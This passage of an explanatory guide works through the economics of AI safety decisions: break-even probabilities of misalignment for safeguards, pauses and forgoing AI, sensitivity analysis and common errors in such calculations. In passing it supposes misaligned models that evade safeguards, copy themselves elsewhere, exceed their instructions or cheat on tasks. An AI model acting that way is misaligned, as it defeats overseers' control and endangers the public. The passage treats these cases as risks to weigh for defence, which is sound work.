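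Delays can also backfire. Bostrom worries that a pause could push development into secret military projects or less cautious countries, or let computing power build up so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. Any of these would lower *s*. If a delay would otherwise reduce the risk by 20% but these effects halve that reduction, the break-even risk rises from 11% to 20%.

### Objections to counting only the living

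A commenter on a forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that people care about more than their own years of life. They may also want their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and the commenter replies that the decision to operate should depend on what the patient wants, not on a planner's calculation.

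Bostrom answers that he is presenting this as only one part of a more complicated view. Concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He agrees that the patient should decide, and says the calculation can still inform the decision. This is a good answer about relatives, but it doesn't address people who want humanity to survive for its own sake. He accepts that their preference would need a separate analysis.

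Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's numbers do imply this unless the chance is very slim. By those numbers, a generation with 40 years left to live should accept a 95% chance of extinction in return for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years, because the gamble gives them 70 years on average. A third commenter replies that most people do care mainly about themselves and their current family and friends. Even if that is true, it describes what people want, and someone who thinks future generations matter morally can still reject the gamble.

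### Giving up AI for good

Bostrom also uses the comparison of 40 years with 1,400 to assess whether people should ever launch superintelligence. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *R*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so the break-even extinction risk, *R*, is 97%. If superintelligence would raise average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk falls to 33%.

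Economic models usually emphasize wealth more. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) explains and extends the model.

Suppose each year of use raises consumption by a proportion *g* and causes extinction with probability *δ*. Running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by *e*^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability *e*^(−*δT*). Another year is worthwhile if the benefit of being richer exceeds the expected loss of life. This is true as long as:

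value of a year of life / a year's consumption < *g* / *δ*

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. With 10% growth, society should therefore start the AI if its yearly extinction risk is below 10% / 6, or 1.7%. If a misaligned AI has a 10% chance per year of causing extinction, the break-even probability of misalignment is 1.7% / 10%, or 17%.

How long to keep the AI running depends on risk aversion, which in these models also measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. As people get richer, another dollar is worth less to them and another year of life is worth more. The table assumes a yearly extinction risk of 1%, at which the AI should be stopped once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

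| Risk aversion | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with now | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, society should never start the AI, regardless of how risk-averse people are, because a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

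In the original model, the economy doesn't grow without the AI. Houlden instead lets it grow by 2% a year, which makes forgoing AI more attractive. In the case this affects most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case society should no longer start it.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause before starting an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, but delays the growth. It is worthwhile only if risk aversion is low, and then only if people discount the future slowly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in some others. Houlden's original calculations of the best length of pause contained a coding error. After a correction in August 2025, pausing was better than not pausing in more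 cases.

### A tolerable risk of 45%, 0.28% or 0.001%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that takes over the economy and all important decisions. If it is aligned, consumption grows by up to 40% a year instead of 1.75%. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately, so *q* is 1 and the extinction risk equals the probability of misalignment.

They measure how good a year is with the utility function:

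*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*θ*) − 1) / (1 − *θ*)

*C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and *θ* is risk aversion. When *θ* is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*. Adding up utility over all future years, with discounting, gives a total *W*₀ without the AI and *W*ₐ with an aligned one. Extinction counts as zero, so building the AI has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ. The break-even probability for giving it up is therefore:

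*p\** = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*ₐ

With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the answer is 45% for a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% for 1.5 and 0.001% for 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, and conclude that society should build such an AI only if it is almost completely safe. (One passage in their paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table shows 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%, the figure in their later discussion.)

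The two lower figures depend heavily on how far above subsistence people start. Growiec and Prettner don't report the starting level of consumption, but their results imply that it is about 47,000 times subsistence. That would mean someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year.

With a risk aversion of 1.5, utility cannot exceed 2. At 47,000 times subsistence, utility is already 1.99, so even infinite wealth would raise it by less than 0.5%, and hardly any risk is worth taking. At 100 times subsistence, utility is 1.8, which leaves much more room for it to rise, so the break-even probability is 6.2% instead of 0.28%.

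| Risk aversion | Break-even starting at 47,000 times subsistence | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even starting at 100 times subsistence | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 64% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 6.2% | 18 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 0.5% | 99 |

The third column shows why the starting level matters. With a risk aversion of 2, the model implies that a year of life is worth 47,000 years' consumption, compared with about six in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A person who valued life that highly would spend almost everything on avoiding tiny risks of death, which nobody does.

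The same problem affects another result. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept an AI that is certain to cause extinction only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With 3% discounting, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future. With a starting point of 100 times subsistence, the minimum delay falls to about 93 years.

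Their results for a risk aversion of 1 are less sensitive to the starting level, and still support large sacrifices for safety. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, society would give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever. If the economy grew by 30% a year, consumption would still return to its initial level in about seven years.

### Why the models disagree

The table puts the main results in the same terms. The figures for delay assume 20% yearly progress in safety, and those for giving up AI that makes people richer assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

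| Safeguard | Break-even risk of extinction | Break-even probability of misalignment if *q* is 10% | If *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar of safety spending, as published | 0.24% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| First dollar of safety spending, including all ten years' cost | 2.4% | 24% | 5% |
| Delaying AI by a year | 11% | Never worthwhile | 22% |
| Giving up AI that makes people live longer | 97% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
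| Giving up AI that makes people richer, risk aversion 1 | 45% | Never worthwhile | 91% |
| Giving up AI that makes people richer, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Giving up AI that makes people richer, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The models behind these rows value the benefits of AI in different ways, so no single set of beliefs leads to all the results. Taken together, some rows imply that giving up AI is justified at a lower risk than spending a dollar to make it safer, which would be strange if they came from one model.

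Part of the disagreement is about how quickly extra wealth loses its value, but this matters less if every model starts from the same value of life. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, the break-even probabilities in Growiec and Prettner's model become 59%, 16% and 8% for risk aversions of 1, 1.5 and 2. The highest is about seven times the lowest, instead of about 40,000 times. Risk aversion still limits what people should risk for wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify at most a 14% chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's living standards.

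Longer lives can justify much larger risks, because people who already have plenty to consume may still want more years to enjoy it. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year. The present value of their remaining life is then 50 years. If AI halved their yearly risk of death, that value would rise to 67 years. They should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death in return, even if the AI made them no richer.

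Bostrom gets 97% by assuming a much larger reduction in mortality and no discounting. Discounting at 3% lowers it to 44%, because most of the extra 1,360 years are too far away to count for much. Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculation. They accept that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive, but point out that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by making it easier to design deadly pathogens.

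Counting future people lowers the break-even risk. If the population stays the same size, longer lives mean fewer births, so the total number of years lived doesn't change. If every year of life also counts equally, whoever lives it, then curing ageing is no reason to risk extinction, although making those years happier could be. In Jones's model of safety spending, including a future generation as large as the present one triples the value of survival and cuts the break-even risk to a third.

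The effect on delay is larger. Someone who counts future people equally need not count each death during the delay as a loss of 1,400 years of life, because other people will live in those years. The main reason not to wait is then the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety research lowers the risk from AI by 20% a year, the break-even extinction risk for waiting falls from 11% to 0.5%. With a *q* of 10%, delay is never worthwhile if only people now alive count, but it becomes worthwhile at a 5% probability of misalignment if future people count equally.

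## Testing how much the answer depends on the inputs

A calculation for a single safeguard can be as sensitive to its assumptions as the published models are. A developer who gets a break-even probability of 1% should check whether errors in the inputs could move that figure enough to change the decision.

### Changing one input at a time

Without provocation, the break-even probability, *C* / (*eqL*), is proportional to the cost and inversely proportional to each of the other three inputs.

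HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising proposals, tells officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. A switching value is the value of an input at which an option stops being worthwhile. The break-even probability is the switching value of the credence in misalignment, and the other inputs have switching values too. The table gives them for a developer whose credence is 2%.

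| Input | Running example | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard cost | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 25% |
| Conditional catastrophe probability | 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophe loss | $1,000 billion | $500 billion |

The 2% credence is twice the 1% break-even, so each input can be wrong by a factor of two before the decision changes. Dividing the credence by the break-even gives this margin for every input. The developer can then ask which inputs could plausibly be wrong by that much. A cost built up from measurements may not be that far off, but *q* and *L* easily could be.

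The margins differ when the inputs are added instead of multiplied. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) uses an invented project called Willow, with benefits of £3.54 million and costs of £2.96 million. Willow stops being worthwhile if its initial investment rises by 29%, but its equipment costs would have to rise by about 155% to have the same effect. The safeguard cost is also a sum, so mistakes in its smaller items matter little. In the earlier breakdown of the $0.5 billion, underestimating staff time by a factor of ten would raise the break-even probability only from 1% to 1.2%.

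### Changing two inputs together

The next table keeps the cost at $0.5 billion and *q* at 10%, and varies the other two inputs.

| Effectiveness | Loss of $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never worthwhile | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 56% | 5.6% | 0.56% | 0.056% |

Raising effectiveness from 50% to 100% only halves the break-even probability, while the range of losses in the table changes it by a factor of 1,000. But effectiveness matters much more if it is lower than expected, since a fall from 50% to 5% multiplies the break-even by ten. Finding out whether a safeguard works at all is therefore more useful than finding out whether it is 80% or 90% effective. If the safeguard might provoke a sound model, a larger loss has little further effect once the break-even is near the minimum described earlier.

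The top left cell shows why changing one input at a time is not enough. Starting from the running example, lowering effectiveness to 5% gives a break-even of 10%, and lowering the loss to $10 billion gives 100%. With either change alone, the safeguard would at least break even if misalignment were certain, but with both changes it would not be worthwhile even then.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the problem with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Varying one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are at the ends of their ranges. With ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

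### Combining all the uncertainties

Suppose the developer is 90% confident that each of the four inputs is within a factor of three of its estimate. If all four were wrong by a factor of three in the direction that raises the break-even probability, the break-even probability would be 81 times as high. But independent errors usually partly cancel, so the likely range is much narrower.

Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, gives formulas for this kind of problem that need only a calculator. They apply when each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the inputs are uncertain by factors *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, their product or ratio is uncertain by a factor *F*, where:

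(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …

With four factors of three, ln *F* is twice ln 3, so *F* is nine. The break-even of 1% then has a 90% range from about 0.1% to 9%. This range is approximate because effectiveness can't exceed 100%. It can be wider if the inputs are correlated, for example if the most dangerous models are also the best at evading safeguards. In such cases it is safer to run the calculation many times with random inputs, as Jones did for safety spending.

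The same formula shows which input to study. Suppose cost and effectiveness are each uncertain by a factor of two, and *q* and *L* each by a factor of ten. The break-even is then uncertain by a factor of 30. Learning the exact cost would reduce this only to 28, but learning *q* would reduce it to 12. Saltelli and colleagues call calculating the total uncertainty an "uncertainty analysis", and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for working out how much of it comes from each input.

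Adding detail to a model doesn't help if it doesn't reduce the largest uncertainty. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a US government model of the risks of storing radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which made the rest of the detail irrelevant. Similarly, a developer who can't say whether *q* is 0.01% or 10% gains little from estimating a safeguard's cost to the nearest million dollars.

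### Averaging the benefit instead of the thresholds

A developer who is unsure about the inputs will get the wrong answer by calculating a break-even for each possible case and taking the average. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the other inputs are the same as in the running example.

| | *q* = 2% | *q* = 18% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averted if the model is misaligned (*eqL*) | $10 billion | $90 billion | $50 billion |
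| Break-even probability | 5% | 0.56% | 2.8% |
| Net gain from the safeguard at a 2% credence | −$0.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion |

A developer who used the average of the two thresholds, 2.8%, would skip the safeguard at a 2% credence and forgo an expected gain of $0.5 billion. The correct break-even probability is the cost divided by the average of *eqL*, or 0.5 / 50 = 1%.

Averaging thresholds is a mistake because it gives the most weight to the cases where the safeguard does least. Suppose there is a 1% chance that *q* is only one in a million, and otherwise it is 10%. The threshold in the unlikely case is 100,000%, which pulls the average above 1,000%. The correct break-even rises only from 1% to 1.01%, because the developer can waste at most $0.5 billion in the unlikely case. If the cost is known, the average of the thresholds is never lower than the correct figure, so averaging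 can only bias the decision towards doing less.

Using the most likely value of each input can cause a similar error. HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value, but lets officials use the expected value instead. For *L*, the two can differ greatly. If there is a 95% chance that the loss would be $1,000 billion and a 5% chance that it would be 100 times as large, the expected loss is $5,950 billion, and the break-even probability is 0.17% instead of the 1% given by the most likely loss. A range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of outcomes would exclude the larger loss. HM Treasury warns that such ranges often fail to capture rare, extreme costs such as those of a pandemic.

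### Deciding when the ranges overlap

The developer can now compare the plausible range of its credence in misalignment with the range of the break-even probability. Suppose the credence could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the break-even is uncertain by a factor of nine. The table varies only the cost of the safeguard.

| Safeguard cost | Range of the break-even | Decision |
|---|---|---|
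| $5 million | 0.001% to 0.09% | Use the safeguard |
| $0.5 billion | 0.1% to 9% | The ranges overlap |
| $50 billion | 11% to 900% | Don't use the safeguard |

In the first and last rows, the decision is the same for any inputs within these ranges. In the middle row, the developer should look for an input that could change the decision and is easy enough to investigate.

An input is worth investigating only if a better estimate could change the decision, however wide its range. At a 2% credence in misalignment, a safeguard that averts $50 billion of loss if the model is misaligned is worth up to $1 billion. If its cost is somewhere between $0.4 billion and $0.8 billion, the developer should use it anyway, so a better cost estimate wouldn't help. But suppose the cost is known to be $0.5 billion and *q* is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If the developer learned that *q* was 2%, it would save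 $0.3 billion by not using the safeguard. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the developer should be willing to pay up to $150 million to learn *q*, or to accept a three-week delay at $50 million a week.

If no such study is available, a developer who can put probabilities on the possible cases should decide using the averages. If the average credence is 2% and the break-even probability calculated from the average inputs is 1%, the safeguard is worthwhile, even if the ranges overlap widely. This assumes that the credence and the other inputs vary independently. If they don't, the developer should average *p* times *eqL* and compare the result with the cost.

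Someone who can't assign probabilities could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. With *eqL* fixed at $50 billion and a credence between 0.5% and 5%, a needless safeguard wastes at most $0.25 billion, while skipping a needed one loses up to $2 billion, so this rule favours the safeguard. But the result depends entirely on the ends of the range, and lowering the top from 5% to 1.4% would reverse it.

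### Keeping the option to change course

*L* already counts a catastrophe as permanent. Imposing a safeguard has additional value when going without it would also be hard to reverse, because the developer can wait for better evidence with the safeguard in place and still lift it later.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, after which it could no longer impose the safeguard. In three months, a test will show for certain whether the model is misaligned. The developer's current credence that it is misaligned is 0.8%. The figures in the running example cover one year, with the cost and the risk spread evenly over that year.

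| Plan | Expected cost and loss ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.80 |
| Keep the safeguard all year | 0.90 |
| Keep it for three months, then publish if the model is sound | 0.53 |

The basic formula favours publishing, because the credence of 0.8% is below the break-even of 1%. But waiting for the test is better than either permanent choice, and it remains better than publishing now at any credence above about 0.25%.

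If the developer instead keeps the weights and can add the safeguard at any time, the break-even for the first three months stays at 1%. The only downside of waiting to add the safeguard until the test finds a problem is the risk during those months, which the formula already includes. There is again extra reason for caution if the model might copy itself elsewhere or if customers would depend on it so much that the developer couldn't restrict it.

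*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its example, a new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what they produce. By the paper's formula, the probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

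Even a risk-neutral society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The first industries adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer because the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities. If every industry could switch back, society should use the technology wherever it was more productive, without waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these inputs are hugely uncertain, so the example supports gradual adoption better than any particular number of years.

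Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the conclusion can reverse if they learn only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful. Suppose also that people value the second period 90% as much as the first.

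- If they learn nothing from using it, AI is worth adopting when the probability of harm is below 25%.
- If full use reveals any harm and people can then stop, the limit rises to 39%. (The working version of the paper has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus, which would make this 61%.)
- If they can't stop, immediate full adoption is best only below 15%.

Learning by use makes sense for harms that people can notice and recover from, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. Developers can't safely learn this way whether a model would kill everyone. They can get some of the benefit by first releasing a model to a few customers and giving it little access to important systems.

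Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a regulator who doesn't know how much a company has learned or how far it undervalues harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result limits how quickly the company can scale up its technology, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. Among policies with this guarantee, the adjustable limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The regulator must be able to enforce the limit.

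### When to calculate again

As models become more capable, *q* rises and the break-even falls. A developer can work out in advance how high *q* would have to be to change the decision. At a 2% credence, with the other inputs from the running example, the safeguard becomes worthwhile when *q* reaches 5%. If *q* is now 1% and doubles every six months, it will reach 5% in about 14 months. If the safeguard takes six months to install, the developer should start work on it in about eight months, when *q* reaches 2.5%.

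Nobody can observe *q* directly, so the developer needs to link these levels to tests of what the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. The developer should recalculate for each new model and whenever an existing one gets new tools, more users or less supervision. It should also recalculate after a serious incident, or when someone finds a way around the safeguard or makes the safeguard much cheaper.

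All the inputs need updating together. If *q* rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes, the break-even falls from 10% to 1%. But if the more capable model also evades the safeguard more often, cutting the safeguard's effectiveness from 50% to 10%, the break-even falls only to 5%. The developer may then need a different safeguard.

A period without a catastrophe is usually a weak reason to relax safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. A year without one lowers the probability of misalignment only to 0.9%, because even a misaligned model would cause no catastrophe that year 90% of the time.

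### Common errors and how to spot them

One example of false precision is a forecast, mentioned by Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, that 510,000 people in the UK would die of Covid-19 if nobody acted to stop it. Varying one input gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. A developer who reports a break-even of 0.83% should be able to explain why it isn't 0.5% or 2%. If the inputs are uncertain by a factor of three, it is more accurate to report "about 1%, and probably between 0.1% and 9%".

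Inputs picked to fit a conclusion are harder to notice, because each may look reasonable. If a developer who doesn't want the safeguard doubles the estimated cost and halves three other inputs (the effectiveness, *q* and *L*), the break-even probability rises from 1% to 16%. Reviewers should ask for the estimates that the developer wrote down before seeing the result, and check whether later changes all push the same way. They can also compare the inputs with those the developer uses elsewhere. If a company tells investors that its next model will do the work of whole research teams, it shouldn't assume in its risk calculation that the model is barely competent.

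Analysts can also manipulate the ranges. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes a seven-point checklist for models that inform policy. The checklist includes checking whether someone has understated uncertainty to justify action or exaggerated it to prevent action. A reviewer can check how often the true values fell within the analyst's earlier ranges. If a company's 90% ranges for the cost of safeguards contained the actual cost only half the time, its new ranges are probably too narrow.

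The same checklist recommends "assumption hunting", or looking for what a model leaves out. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposes involving the people a policy affects, who may know things the modellers don't. For an AI safeguard, these people could include customers who would lose access, engineers who would respond to alerts, and members of the public who would bear the risk.

Several other mistakes are visible in the calculation itself.

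| Error | How a reviewer can spot it |
|---|---|
| *p* and *q* use different definitions of "misaligned" | Ask whether a model that cheats on tasks but has no hidden goal counts as misaligned, and check that both numbers fit the answer |
| Cost and risk cover different periods | Look for a yearly cost beside a lifetime risk, or the reverse |
| Cost and loss cover different people | Check whether the loss stops at the company's own assets while the cost includes its users |
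| The baseline is wrong | Check that the cost excludes money already spent and work the developer would do anyway |
| The analyst averaged the thresholds | Divide the average cost by the average *eqL* and compare |
| Effectiveness comes only from familiar attacks | Ask for results from attacks that the safeguard's designers had not seen |
| The calculation leaves out side effects | Add provocation and the risk from rivals' models, and see whether the decision changes |
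| The estimates are too optimistic | Raise the cost and lower the effectiveness by as much as similar projects missed their forecasts |

HM Treasury requires the last of these adjustments because officials tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. If safeguards typically cost 20% more than developers expect and are 20% less effective, the break-even probability in the running example rises from 1% to 1.5%. A developer who would rather avoid the safeguard may instead overestimate its cost and underestimate its effectiveness, so the reviewer should base the correction on that developer's record where one exists.
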